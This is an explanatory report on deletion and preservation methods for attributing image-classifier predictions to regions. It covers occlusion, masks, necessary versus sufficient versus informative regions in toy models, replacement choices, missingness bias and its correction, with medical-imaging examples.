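# Deletion and preservation methods for attributing predictions to image features

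## Heat maps and the removal of image regions

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a score for each category on a fixed list. Feature attribution is the attempt to divide the credit for one of those scores among the parts of the picture. The result is usually a heat map, a coloured overlay in which warmer colours mark the pixels with more credit.

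Many attribution methods remove part of the image, run the classifier again and compare the new score with the original. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, counted 26 methods built on removal, for images and other kinds of data. They traced the reasoning to John Stuart Mill's "method of difference", which looks for the cause of an outcome by comparing two cases that are alike except for one circumstance.

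A deletion method looks for a small region whose removal changes the prediction, while a preservation method looks for a small region that keeps the prediction when the rest of the image is removed. The two methods can find different regions, for example in medical images, where one disease can leave several marks on the same image.

### What a classifier outputs

The final layer of a classifier produces one number per category, the class score, which can be any real number. Most classifiers for everyday photographs then convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. If $s_c$ is the score of category $c$, its softmax probability is

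$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},$$

where the sum runs over all the categories. The probabilities add up to 1, so the categories compete. Take three categories, dog, cat and ball, with scores of 3, 1 and 0. The probabilities come to about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Now raise the cat score to 3 and leave the others alone. The probability of "dog" falls to 0.49, although the dog score has not moved. A fall in a softmax probability can therefore mean that evidence for the category has gone, or that evidence for a rival has come in.

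Classifiers for chest X-rays need to treat each finding separately, because one patient can have both an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. In *Explaining COVID-19 and Thoracic Pathology Model Predictions by Identifying Informative Input Features*, Khakzar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a network with a separate yes-or-no output for each of eight findings. Networks of this type commonly apply the sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, to each score $s$, which gives every finding its own probability between 0 and 1. These probabilities need not add up to 1, and changing the score for one finding does not affect the probabilities of the others.

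### What a heat map claims

*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026) illustrates what a physician might receive by pairing the machine diagnosis "atelectasis", a partial collapse of the lung, with an X-ray on which colour marks the features relevant to the network's classification. Such a picture implies that the output depended more on the coloured pixels than on the others.

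What it means for a prediction to rest on part of an image is less settled than a heat map suggests. In *Do Explanations Explain?*, Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) note that different attribution methods identify different features as important. They ask whether some of the maps are wrong or whether each is a correct answer to a different question. They also warn against checking a map only against human annotations, since a network need not use the same features as people.

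Explaining the model means finding the pixels that its output depends on, which is a different task from finding where the illness shows in the patient. In *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, Qiu (2026) describes a map that overlapped better with radiologists' boxes at loose thresholds but agreed less well with the classifier's own responses to covered regions. Qiu calls this map "a localizer, not an explanation of the model".

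Attribution methods also differ in how they use the network. A gradient map uses the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, which measures how fast the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. A class-activation map adds up the feature grids in a late layer, each weighted by its connection to the class. Removal methods change the picture by a visible amount and record the new output, and in their basic form they need no access to the network's interior. However, they take more computing time. Qian, Li and colleagues (2023) note in *Recent Advances in Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Magnetic Resonance Imaging* that methods that work through the interior need one fast pass back through the network, while methods that perturb the input need many runs.

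### Masks

A mask is a precise way to write down which part of an image to remove. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, define it as a function that gives each pixel $u$ a value $m(u)$ between 0 and 1. With a constant colour as the replacement, the edited image is

$$x'(u) = m(u)\,x(u) + (1 - m(u))\,r,$$

where $x(u)$ is the original pixel and $r$ is the replacement colour. At $m(u)=1$ the pixel stays as it was. At $m(u)=0$ the replacement takes over completely. Values in between mix the two: a pixel of brightness 200, a replacement of 120 and a mask value of 0.25 give 50 + 90 = 140. Papers differ on which end of the scale means removal. Throughout, 1 means kept and 0 means removed, whatever the convention of the original paper.

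Fractional values let the mask vary smoothly, so a computer can use a gradient to improve it in small steps instead of trying every possible shape. The simplest removal method skips this optimization and moves a square of zeros across a field of ones.

Removing an image region always means replacing its pixels with other values, because the usual kind of network requires a value at every pixel. The choice of replacement can alter the result.

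### Sliding-patch occlusion

The simplest removal method is also the oldest for image networks. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) covered one portion of a photograph after another with a grey square and recorded the classifier's output each time, to find out whether it was locating the object or relying on the surroundings. Removal goes back further outside images. Covert and colleagues list a 2001 technique that fits separate linear models to different subsets of the variables.

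The procedure starts with one run on the untouched image, to get the probability of the class in question. A square patch then covers the top left corner, and the network runs again. The patch moves along by a fixed step, row by row, until it has visited the whole image. The credit for each position is the original probability minus the probability with the patch in place:

$$\text{credit}(j) = p_c(x) - p_c(x \text{ with patch } j \text{ covered}).$$

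Suppose the network gives an image a probability of 0.92 for the class "dog", and covering the dog's face lowers this to 0.55. The face patch gets a credit of 0.92 − 0.55 = 0.37. If covering a corner of the lawn leaves 0.91, the lawn patch gets 0.01. A credit can also be negative, when covering the patch hides something that counted against the class. The credits need not add up to 0.92, because each one compares the original with a single altered copy in which everything outside the patch is still there.

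Zeiler and Fergus found that the probability of the correct class dropped sharply when the square covered the object, and they concluded that the model was locating objects. One of their pictures shows a Pomeranian with a tennis ball. The most probable label remained "pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but it became "tennis ball" when the square hid the dog's face and left the ball visible. This is an example of softmax categories competing in a real network.

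In another of their examples, a picture of a car, the most active feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to text on the bodywork, but covering regions of the image showed that the class probability was most sensitive to the wheel. The strongest activity in that layer therefore did not identify the region on which the output depended most.

The method is still used in medicine, almost unchanged. In *Automated Classification of Endometrial Pathologies Using Artificial Intelligence*, Bais, Kokkas and colleagues (2026) trained a network to tell fibroids from two kinds of polyp in pictures taken by a camera inside the uterus. They resized an image to 384 × 384 pixels, replaced non-overlapping 32 × 32 patches with the image's mean colour, and credited each patch with the resulting drop in confidence for the predicted class. On a fibroid image, the largest drops fell in a central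 area that matched the visible fibroid, with smaller drops towards the rim of the camera's field.

Bais and colleagues take this as support for the clinical credibility of their model, but the support is weak. The map comes from one image, chosen because the network had classified it correctly. On the validation set, the same network mistook 18 of 34 fibroid images for polyps, and the map gives no information about those errors.

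A grid of 12 by 12 patches takes 144 runs plus one for the original, or about 19 seconds at their reported 129 milliseconds per run. Three-dimensional scans can require far more runs. Chattopadhyay, Kush and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-modal deep learning and explainable AI for predicting multiple dementia-related neuropathologies*, moved a cube of 3 × 3 × 3 voxels (the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels) through brain scans of 91 × 109 × 91 voxels. Even without overlap, the cube has more than 32,000 positions per scan.

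Removing larger patches saves time but shows less precisely which regions matter. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), large patches may remove several features at once, while small ones can amplify noise and give unstable estimates. No single size suits every image, since a small nodule and an enlarged heart take up very different areas of an X-ray.

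### Two signs of one disease

Sliding-patch occlusion can miss evidence that appears in more than one place. This problem is harder than choosing a patch size, because it remains even with a perfect patch and unlimited computing time. Suppose that an X-ray shows signs of pneumonia in both lungs, and that a network gives pneumonia a high probability. Covering the sign in the left lung does not change the output, because the right lung still shows enough. Covering only the sign in the right lung does not change it either. The method therefore gives both signs zero credit, and the heat map is blank where the disease is visible.

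In *Deep-Learning-Based Group Pointwise Spatial Mapping of Structure to Function in Glaucoma*, Chen, Ishikawa and colleagues (2024) used occlusion to match regions of the optic nerve head to points in a patient's field of vision. They assumed that removing a region related to the output will significantly alter the prediction, and that removing an irrelevant region will not. The two-lung X-ray is a counterexample to the first half of this assumption, because each sign bears on the diagnosis, but removing one doesn't change the prediction as long as the other is there.

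Gradient maps do not solve this problem, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) call saturation. Their paper, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrates it with a toy network that has two inputs. The output grows with the sum of the inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays flat. When both inputs equal 1, setting either of them to zero does not change the output. The gradient is also zero, since a tiny change on the flat stretch has no effect.

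Each of the two zeros correctly shows that removing that sign alone would not change the prediction. This is useful to someone who wants to know whether the diagnosis depends on a doubtful shadow in the left lung. But a reader would be wrong to conclude from the two zeros together that neither lung mattered, because the output would fall if both signs were removed.

Khakzar and colleagues argue in their 2022 paper that equal credit is desirable when either of two features is enough to produce the prediction. To test for this without guessing what a network has learned, they start from an image of random noise and use optimisation to create two patches, each of which produces the same output for a chosen class alone as the pair does together. An attribution method that favours one patch over the other gets a lower score. However, they chose to require equal credit, and the network's behaviour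 does not dictate it. Someone who wants to know only which features are necessary for the prediction can reasonably reject this requirement.

An obvious fix is to cover two patches at a time. The 144 patches of the uterus images form 10,296 pairs, which would take around 22 minutes at the speed that Bais and colleagues measured. Three signs would require covering three patches at a time, and there are 2¹⁴⁴, or about 2 × 10⁴³, possible combinations of patches in all, too many for any computer to try. Smoothly varying masks let Fong and Vedaldi search for a whole region at once instead, whatever its shape and however many pieces it has.

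Deletion and preservation methods can produce different maps of the same X-ray. If an X-ray shows a sign of disease in each lung and either sign is enough for the model to predict the disease, a deletion method has to cover both signs to change the prediction, so it marks both lungs. A preservation method may mark only one lung, because one sign is enough to keep the prediction. A physician who read the preservation map as a complete list of findings would wrongly conclude that the disease affected only one lung. Khakzar and colleagues wrote in 2021 that for chest X-rays it is desirable to highlight every cue that predicts the disease.

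## Three meanings of importance: necessary, sufficient and informative

In the X-ray with pneumonia in both lungs, the sign in the left lung is sufficient for the model's prediction but not necessary. It may also be informative, meaning that someone who saw only that part of the image could better guess the model's output. All three terms have exact definitions, and a few toy models that can be worked out by hand show how much they can differ.

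### Sufficient and necessary regions

Both definitions involve a model, an image $x$, a region $S$ and a replacement for the removed pixels. Let $x_S$ be the image that keeps $S$ and replaces everything else, and let $x_{-S}$ be the image that replaces $S$ and keeps everything else. Let $\hat y$ be the model's prediction, either the top category or a yes-or-no answer about one finding. Then

$$S \text{ is sufficient if } \hat y(x_S) = \hat y(x), \qquad S \text{ is necessary if } \hat y(x_{-S}) \neq \hat y(x).$$

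Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, define both notions in this way, with a masking function that supplies the replacement. They also require the region to be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it meets the same definition. It helps to keep this requirement separate, because a sufficient region can contain many pixels that aren't needed. A smallest region, by contrast, has the least area of all the regions that meet the definition.

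Removing $S$ is the same as keeping everything except $S$. If both tests use the same replacement, a region is therefore necessary exactly when the rest of the image is not sufficient. In the blank heat map for the two-lung X-ray, a zero for the left lung means that the rest of the image is sufficient.

When a model gives a fully masked image the same prediction as the original, the minimal sufficient set is empty, as Kelly and Chockler note. If a classifier labels a plain grey square "no pneumonia", for example, the set is empty for every chest image that it labels the same way, and a preservation method would have nothing to find.

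Some definitions are graded rather than based on whether the prediction flips. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) averages the model's score over many possible replacements for the removed parts of the image. A region is sufficient if keeping only that region gives an average score within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the original score. It is necessary if removing it brings the average score within $\epsilon$ of a baseline, the average score when the whole image is replaced.

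Lowering the score to the baseline and changing the prediction are different tests. Suppose the original score is 0.9, the baseline is 0.1 and the model answers "yes" above 0.5. A region whose removal lowers the score to 0.45 changes the answer, but 0.45 is still well above the baseline, so the region fails the graded test at a tolerance of 0.1. A region can also pass the graded test without changing the answer. In one brain scan from the same paper, masking all the regions marked by the necessity method left a score of about 0.64, which was also the model's score for the average image. The marked area therefore counts as necessary, although a cut-off of 0.5 would still put the masked scan in the "haemorrhage" class.

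Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) define sufficiency more strictly in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*. They call a set of features sufficient only if the prediction stays the same for every value the other features could take within a fixed distance of their original values. Testing one grey replacement doesn't prove this, because another replacement might change the prediction.

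### Three toy models

Suppose an image contains three non-overlapping regions of equal area, A, B and C. The rest of the image has no effect on the score, which is always either 0.9 ("yes") or 0.1 ("no").

In Model 1, the score is 0.9 if region A or region B is present, and 0.1 otherwise. Keeping either region alone gives 0.9, so each is a smallest sufficient region. Removing either one leaves the score at 0.9 because the other is still there. The score drops to 0.1 only when both are removed, so the smallest necessary region is A and B together. Occluding one region at a time therefore gives each a credit of 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.

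In Model 1, the pair is necessary, but neither member is necessary on its own. In *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021) measure necessity and sufficiency for sets of features because scores for individual features can miss how features interact.

*Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) includes an example that resembles Model 1, a photograph of several seals. The smallest sufficient region found shows parts of one seal's face, including whiskers, and the classifier is over 90% confident in "seal" from that region alone. The region whose removal destroys the prediction is much larger because it has to cover the evidence from the other seals as well. The brain scans in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* show the same pattern. In the scans shown, the sufficient regions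 cover one or two haemorrhages but never all of them, while the necessary regions include at least part of every haemorrhage. In one patient with bleeding in both frontal lobes, the sufficient region marks only the left side.

**Model 2: A and B.** The score is 0.9 if both A and B are present and 0.1 otherwise. The smallest necessary and sufficient regions swap compared with Model 1. Neither region is sufficient alone, so the smallest sufficient region is A with B. Removing either one lowers the score to 0.1, so A and B are each a smallest necessary region. Occlusion now credits each with 0.8. The credits add up to 1.6, twice the total fall from 0.9 to 0.1, because removing either region alone causes the full fall.

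**Model 3** gives a score of 0.9 if A is present together with at least one of B and C. The smallest sufficient regions are A with B, and A with C. The smallest necessary region is A alone, so a deletion method that looks for the smallest region will mark only A. Occlusion gives 0.8 to A and 0 to B and C. Yet A by itself scores only 0.1, so the deletion map doesn't show the whole basis of the prediction.

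The thesis *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives a text example with this structure. The word "Tastes" together with "good" is a minimal sufficient set for one prediction, and so is "Tastes" together with "refreshing". Many explanation methods return only one such set. The thesis also describes the SIS method, which returns several sets but does not let them share a feature. After finding "Tastes" with "good", SIS therefore cannot find "Tastes" with "refreshing". For Model 3, this rule would report A with B but not A with C.

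Only some of the regions that get a zero from occlusion are irrelevant. Khakzar and colleagues (2022) define a null feature as one whose removal never changes the output, whichever other features are present. In Model 1, C meets this definition and is irrelevant. B also gets a zero from occlusion but is not a null feature, because removing it changes the output once A is gone. *The Struggles of Feature-Based Explanations* (2020) makes the related point that even trivial models can have more than one correct explanation for a single prediction.

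### Minimal and smallest regions

In Model 3, B and C together form another minimal necessary region besides A. Removing both lowers the score to 0.1, but putting either one back restores it to 0.9, so removing only one is not enough. The pair is minimal but not the smallest necessary region, because it covers twice the area of A.

Bassan and colleagues call these two properties subset-minimal and cardinally-minimal, where the latter means having the fewest features. They describe a standard greedy search for a subset-minimal sufficient set, which starts with all the features and tries to drop them one at a time. The same idea works for a necessary region. For Model 3, start with A, B and C all removed, so that the score is 0.1, and try to put each region back:

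1. Put A back. B and C are still missing, so the score stays at 0.1 and A can remain in the image.
2. Put B back. The score rises to 0.9, so B has to come out again.
3. Put C back. The score rises to 0.9 again, so C has to come out too.

The search ends with B and C removed. If it had tried B first, then C and then A, it would have ended with only A removed. Both regions are minimal, and the order of the steps determines which one the search returns.

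A greedy search needs only one check per feature, but finding a smallest sufficient set can take exponentially many checks as the number of features grows, according to Bassan and colleagues. They avoid this for neural additive models, which add up a separate contribution from each feature, by ranking the features one by one and then looking for the shortest part of the ranking that is sufficient. This method does not work for an ordinary image classifier, because the effect of one region can depend on which others are present.

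The smallest region also depends on how many pixels each sign covers. If A covered more pixels than B and C together, the smallest necessary region in Model 3 would be B with C, even though the model's rule had not changed. On an X-ray, a deletion method could select two small nodules instead of one large shadow just because the nodules together cover less area.

The greedy search has a further weakness when it uses a single replacement. It drops features one at a time, which works reliably only if adding more of the image to a sufficient region never undoes the prediction. A classifier with this property is called monotonic, and Kelly and Chockler show that image classifiers can lack it. In their example, a network classified both a small set of pixels and the whole photograph as "ladybug", but adding at most 20 pixels to the small set changed the prediction to "eft", a young newt.

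**Model 4 (exclusive-or)** shows this failure clearly. Its score is 0.9 if an odd number of the three regions is present and 0.1 otherwise. The full image contains all three, so the answer is "yes". Removing any one leaves two, which changes the answer to "no", so the greedy search for a sufficient region stops at once and reports all three. But A alone would have been enough, because one is also an odd number. Each region is both necessary and sufficient by itself, while every pair is neither.

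### Informative regions

Sufficiency and necessity describe what happens to one image. Information describes a whole population of images, in which regions are sometimes present and sometimes absent. The standard measure starts from entropy, the amount of uncertainty about a quantity $Y$, in bits:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y).$$

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. The mutual information between $Y$ and a region $A$ is the average fall in entropy from learning about the region,

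$$I(Y;A) = H(Y) - H(Y|A),$$

where $H(Y|A)$ is the average uncertainty that remains once $A$ is known. A region is informative about $Y$ if this number is above zero. Here $Y$ is the model's yes-or-no output. Information about the true diagnosis is a separate quantity, which can be different for the same region.

This third kind of importance is the one that Khakzar and colleagues sought in their 2021 work on chest X-rays.

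To calculate information for the toy models, suppose that each region has a probability of 1/2 of appearing in an image, independently of the others. In Model 1, the answer is "yes" unless A and B are both absent, so it is "yes" in three images out of four, which gives an entropy of 0.811 bits. If A is present, the answer is "yes" and no uncertainty remains. If A is absent, the answer depends on B, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so A carries 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits of information about the answer.

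A also carries 0.311 bits in Model 2. The answer is "yes" in only one image out of four, which again means an entropy of 0.811 bits. If A is absent, the answer is "no", and if A is present, the answer depends on B. *Multivariate information measures* (Timme, Alford and colleagues, 2011) lists these values for the AND gate, which follows the same rule as Model 2: 0.311 bits for each input and 0.811 for the two together. A is therefore equally informative in Model 1, where it is sufficient but not necessary, and in Model 2, where it is necessary but not sufficient.

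In Model 3, three of the eight possible images get a "yes", for an entropy of 0.954 bits. If B is present, the answer depends on A alone, and 1 bit of uncertainty remains. If B is absent, a "yes" requires both A and C, which happens one time in four, and 0.811 bits remain. The average is 0.906 bits, so B provides about 0.049 bits of information about the answer. C provides the same amount, and A provides 0.549 bits. The smallest deletion removes only A, even though B and C are also informative.

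In Model 4, each region alone carries 0 bits of information about the output. Knowing that A is present leaves the number of regions present equally likely to be odd or even, and so does knowing about any two regions. Predicting the output requires knowing about all three.

### Information that depends on what is already known

How much a region adds can depend on what someone knows already. Conditional mutual information measures this. Harder, Salge and Polani (2012), in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*, write it as a difference, which for regions A and B is

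$$I(Y;B|A) = I(Y;A,B) - I(Y;A).$$

The information B adds once A is known is the information A and B carry together minus the information A carries alone. Griffith and Koch (2012), in *Quantifying synergistic mutual information*, give the simplest case, in which two variables are identical copies and each determines the output. Each copy carries 1 bit about the output, and the two together also carry 1 bit, so once the first copy is known, the second adds 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

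**Model 5 (a copy).** Suppose B appears in exactly the same images as A, and the score is 0.9 if A is present and 0.1 otherwise. The model does not use B, but B still carries 1 bit of information about the output, because knowing whether B is present is enough to know whether A is.

In Model 1, A and B are each sufficient, but they do not behave like a pair of copies. B carries 0.311 bits alone but 0.811 − 0.311 = 0.5 bits once A is known, because A and B appear independently and B determines the prediction when A is absent.

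In this report, "redundancy" means that an image contains two or more regions, each of which is sufficient without the others, whereas in information theory it usually means information about the output that two variables share. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) explains how to divide the total information that two variables carry about the output into four parts: the information unique to each variable, the information they share, and the "synergistic" information available only from both together. The ordinary information quantities give only three equations for these four unknowns, so any such division needs a further definition, and several rival definitions exist.

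The AND gate shows how the two uses of "redundancy" differ. Harder and colleagues calculate that its inputs share 0.311 bits about the output and that the other 0.5 bits are synergistic. The inputs are independent, but they share information about the output because the absence of either one makes it "no". By this measure Model 2 contains redundant information, but when A and B are both present neither is sufficient alone, so the image contains no redundancy in the sense used here. Griffith and Koch are more cautious about the exact division and at first establish only that the synergistic part is more than 0.189 bits and at most 0.5 bits.

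Watson and colleagues treat necessity and sufficiency themselves as averages over a population. They measure the sufficiency of A by the probability of a "yes" given that A is present, and its necessity by the probability that A is present given a "yes". They compare these to a classifier's precision and recall. A has a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 2/3 in Model 1, and a sufficiency of 1/2 and a necessity of 1 in Model 2. These measures therefore distinguish the two models, which mutual information could not. In Model 4, however, both are 1/2, no better than chance, even though removing A from the full image changes the answer every time.

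### Which conclusions follow

The table gives the results for an image that contains A, B and C. The last column shows how many bits each region adds for someone who already knows the other two.

| Model | Smallest sufficient region | Smallest necessary region | Occlusion credit for A, B, C | Bits alone for A, B, C | Bits once the others are known for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: A or B | A; or B | A with B | 0, 0, 0 | 0.311, 0.311, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
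| 2: A and B | A with B | A; or B | 0.8, 0.8, 0 | 0.311, 0.311, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 3: A, with B or C | A with B; or A with C | A | 0.8, 0, 0 | 0.549, 0.049, 0.049 | 0.75, 0.25, 0.25 |
| 4: an odd number present | A; or B; or C | A; or B; or C | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 5: A only, with B a copy of A | A | A | 0.8, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Region A is sufficient but not necessary in Model 1, and necessary but not sufficient in Model 2, so neither property implies the other. Under the definition based on a change of prediction, a region is necessary if and only if the rest of the image, kept alone, fails to preserve the prediction. Under the graded definitions, this equivalence can fail, because the rest of the image alone can produce an intermediate score, too low for it to count as sufficient but too high for the removed region to count as necessary.

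Other inferences need a monotonic classifier. With one, finding two separate sufficient regions proves that neither is necessary, because removing one leaves the other in place. Kelly and Chockler prove that, for monotonic classifiers, every sufficient region overlaps every necessary one. Neither rule holds for Model 4, where the separate regions A and B are each both sufficient and necessary.

A region can be informative without being necessary or sufficient. In Model 3, B carries 0.049 bits but is neither. In Model 5, B carries a full bit about the output, although the model does not use B. A region can also be necessary without being informative alone. Each region in Model 4 carries 0 bits alone, but removing any of them changes the prediction.

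The last column is more closely connected to necessity. In the first four models, it equals the share of cases in which the region decides the answer. In Model 3, for example, B decides the answer only when A is present and C is absent, which happens in one case out of four, so its value is 0.25 bits. If the regions vary independently and a region is necessary in even one possible image, it must therefore add some information once all the others are known. But a region that adds information need not be necessary in a particular image. B adds 0.25 bits on average but is not necessary in the image that contains all three regions. The connection does not hold in Model 5, where A is necessary but adds nothing once B is known. This is because no image in the population contains B without A, although removing A creates one.

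Published work sometimes confuses necessary with sufficient. Fong and Vedaldi used a deletion search on a photograph of a Pekinese dog and found that blurring the face was enough to suppress the class. They listed the face among the "minimally sufficient parts" of their images. They had shown that the face was necessary, but to show that it was sufficient, they would have had to keep the face and blur everything else.

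## What replaces a removed region

Whether a region counts as necessary or sufficient depends on what replaces the removed pixels, so a claim that a region is necessary for a prediction is incomplete without the replacement method. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) replaced the birds in 1,000 photographs in four ways. A standard classifier correctly classified 92.3% of the original photographs. That fell to 26.4% when they blurred the bird, 13.3% when they painted it grey, 8.9% when a neural network drew background in its place, and 4.4% when they used random noise. For at least 22% of the photographs, the classifier was therefore right with blur and wrong with noise, although the same pixels had been replaced.

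### Constant colour, noise and blur

Fong and Vedaldi wanted to imitate a plausible change in the scene, such as a photograph taken without the object. They had no access to the process that produced the image, so they used three stand-ins. Besides the constant colour $r$, they tried noise and blur. With 1 meaning "kept", the formulas are

$$x'(u) = m(u)\,x(u) + (1-m(u))\,\eta(u) \quad \text{(noise)},$$

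$$x'(u) = \int g_{\sigma_0(1-m(u))}(v-u)\,x(v)\,dv \quad \text{(blur)}.$$

In the first, $\eta(u)$ is a random value drawn separately for each pixel from a bell curve. In the second, each pixel becomes a weighted average of its neighbours, and $g_\sigma$ is a bell-shaped weighting whose width is $\sigma$ pixels. The width is zero where $m(u)=1$, which leaves the pixel alone, and reaches its maximum $\sigma_0 = 10$ where $m(u)=0$. (The printed formula has $m(u)$ in place of $1-m(u)$, which would blur the kept pixels.)

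Filling a region with a constant colour erases everything inside it but leaves its outline, so the bird's shape is still visible in Agarwal and Nguyen's greyed-out example. No colour is neutral in a medical image, either. Air usually appears black on an X-ray or CT scan, so a black square over a lung opacity (a pale patch where something denser has replaced air) can resemble healthy, air-filled lung. The pneumonia score may then fall partly because the square has added evidence of health. Over the heart, the same square would look like air in a place where there should be none.

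Replacing a region with noise leaves no trace of the original pixels, but it adds grain and sharp contrasts. Fong and Vedaldi found that optimised masks exploited artifacts of the network more with noise or constant colours than with blur.

Blur has the opposite weakness, because it keeps coarse shapes. A blur of width $\sigma$ multiplies the contrast of a striped pattern with a period of $L$ pixels by $e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/L^2}$. At $\sigma = 10$, stripes 20 pixels apart keep less than 1% of their contrast, while stripes 100 pixels apart keep 82%. On an X-ray 224 pixels wide, this blur would erase a small nodule but barely affect an enlarged heart. Covert and colleagues give mountains as an example of something blur fails to remove. They argue that blur is not a full removal, since the edited image still depends on the pixels it was supposed to remove.

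Blurring a whole photograph can still leave a good deal of evidence for its original class. Across 2,000 fully blurred photographs, Agarwal and Nguyen measured an average confidence of 0.32 in that class, compared with 0.001 for a random guess among 1,000 classes.

Some results hold across different replacements. Fong and Vedaldi learned masks with blur, simplified them, and then applied them to 5,000 photographs with each of the three replacements. The class probability fell quickly under all three, which suggests that the masked regions matter for more than one kind of replacement.

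### Missingness bias

All of these fills produce images unlike anything in the training data, and a classifier's outputs on such images can be erratic. In one of Agarwal and Nguyen's examples, a network assigned the correct class a probability of 0.832 for a photograph of a freight car. Covering part of the car with a grey patch lowered the probability to 0.391, while greying out pieces of the background, with the car still in view, lowered it to 0.003. The car would therefore not count as a sufficient region in a preservation test with a grey fill.

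Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) named this effect in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They blacked out squares of 16 × 16 pixels in everyday photographs and ran the images through ResNet-50, a common convolutional network (one that slides small filters across the image). As they blacked out more squares, the network's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Once a quarter of the image was missing, most predictions had little to do with the photograph. This happened even when they blacked out the least relevant squares first.

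The vision transformer used for comparison handles an image as a set of patches, each with a code for its position. It can run on an incomplete set, so the unwanted patches were removed without being replaced. The transformer kept its original prediction with large parts of the image missing, and when the prediction did change, the new one was usually related to the old.

They then tested how the bias affects LIME, a method that switches random segments of an image off and fits a simple additive model to the resulting scores, by repeating the analysis with eight fill colours. For the convolutional network, the segments ranked most important under different colours agreed hardly more than random choices would have. Removing the segments that LIME ranked highest changed the network's answers about as fast as removing random ones. Agarwal and Nguyen saw a likely cause in their own LIME runs,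 where about 20.5% of the greyed-out copies received one of only three labels, "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood" (a mushroom).

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) found the same problem in medical images in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. A transformer that had correctly classified a brain scan as showing a tumour switched its answer to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, although the tumour was still visible. The shift towards "healthy" persisted when they did not black out the central patches, where a tumour was most likely to be.

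This bias affects both deletion and preservation methods. In a deletion search, irrelevant tissue can look necessary because blacking it out changes the prediction. In a preservation search, a tumour that should be sufficient can fail the test because everything around it is black, so the search has to keep extra tissue to restore the original prediction.

### Correcting the bias after training

Jain and colleagues found that retraining the convolutional network on images with half of the patches missing reduced the bias. However, retraining takes a lot of compute, and the heat map then describes the retrained network rather than the original. Sridhar and colleagues instead propose MCal, which leaves the network unchanged and adjusts only its final scores.

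They measure the bias by comparing how often each class comes up on intact and on masked images. If $p_c$ is the share of intact images that the model assigns to class $c$, and $p'_c$ is the share of masked ones, the bias is

$$\sum_c p'_c \log \frac{p'_c}{p_c}.$$

Suppose a model classifies half of the intact scans as "tumour" and half as "healthy", but only 20% of the masked scans as "tumour". With logarithms to base 2, the bias is 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5) + 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5), or about 0.28 bits. The bias depends only on the totals, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. If masking changed ten predictions from "tumour" to "healthy" and ten from "healthy" to "tumour", the bias would be zero.

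MCal replaces the vector of class scores $z$ with $Wz + b$, where the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ are the only learned parameters. For the brain scans, which fall into four classes, that makes 20 parameters. Sridhar and colleagues fit them to pairs of intact and masked images, so that the corrected prediction on the masked copy matches the model's original prediction on the intact one. The fitting problem is convex, so a gradient search can't get stuck at a false optimum, and their runs of 5,000 steps took five seconds or less. They recommend a separate correction for each level of masking, and for images they used sixteen levels, from no patches masked to 15/16 of them.

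The tests covered brain scans, chest X-rays, microscope images of breast tissue, medical exam questions and tables of patient data. MCal often left less bias than retraining did. Retraining did best on the brain scans, where the remaining bias was 0.00067, compared with 0.027 on the chest X-rays and 0.022 on the breast tissue images. MCal's advantage seems to come from using a separate correction for each level, since a single correction for all levels typically did worse than retraining. Built-in support for missing data did not reliably reduce bias, and appeared to increase it on two of the tabular datasets.

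MCal is less suited to testing whether a region is necessary. Its target is always the answer on the intact scan, even when the black patches cover the tumour. It uses only the scores, not the locations of the missing patches. If it learns to add 2 to the tumour score at some level of masking, it adds 2 whether or not the tumour is still visible, which could restore the answer "tumour" when the tumour is covered. The published tests show better explanations on average, but this could still happen on a particular scan.

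### Replacements drawn by a generator

Another way to avoid strange inputs is to fill the hole with something plausible. In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) argue that any explanation relying on inputs far from the training data is unsatisfactory, because the classifier's behaviour there is ill-defined. Their method, FIDO, uses an inpainter, a network trained to fill holes in photographs. It learns a probability of being kept for every pixel, starting from 0.5, and repeats these steps:

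1. Draw a small batch of masks at random, in which each pixel is either kept or removed according to its current probability.
2. Give the kept pixels to the inpainter, which draws the missing ones.
3. Run the classifier on the completed images and convert the probability $p$ of the class into log-odds, $s = \log p - \log(1-p)$.
4. Adjust the probabilities to reduce the loss, using a smooth approximation to the random choices so that a gradient exists.

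The loss for deletion is the average of $s$ plus a penalty for each removed pixel. For preservation, it is the average of $-s$ plus a penalty for each kept pixel. The published formulas swap these penalties, which contradicts the paper's definition of the mask. After 300 batches, or about a minute per image, the probabilities serve as the heat map.

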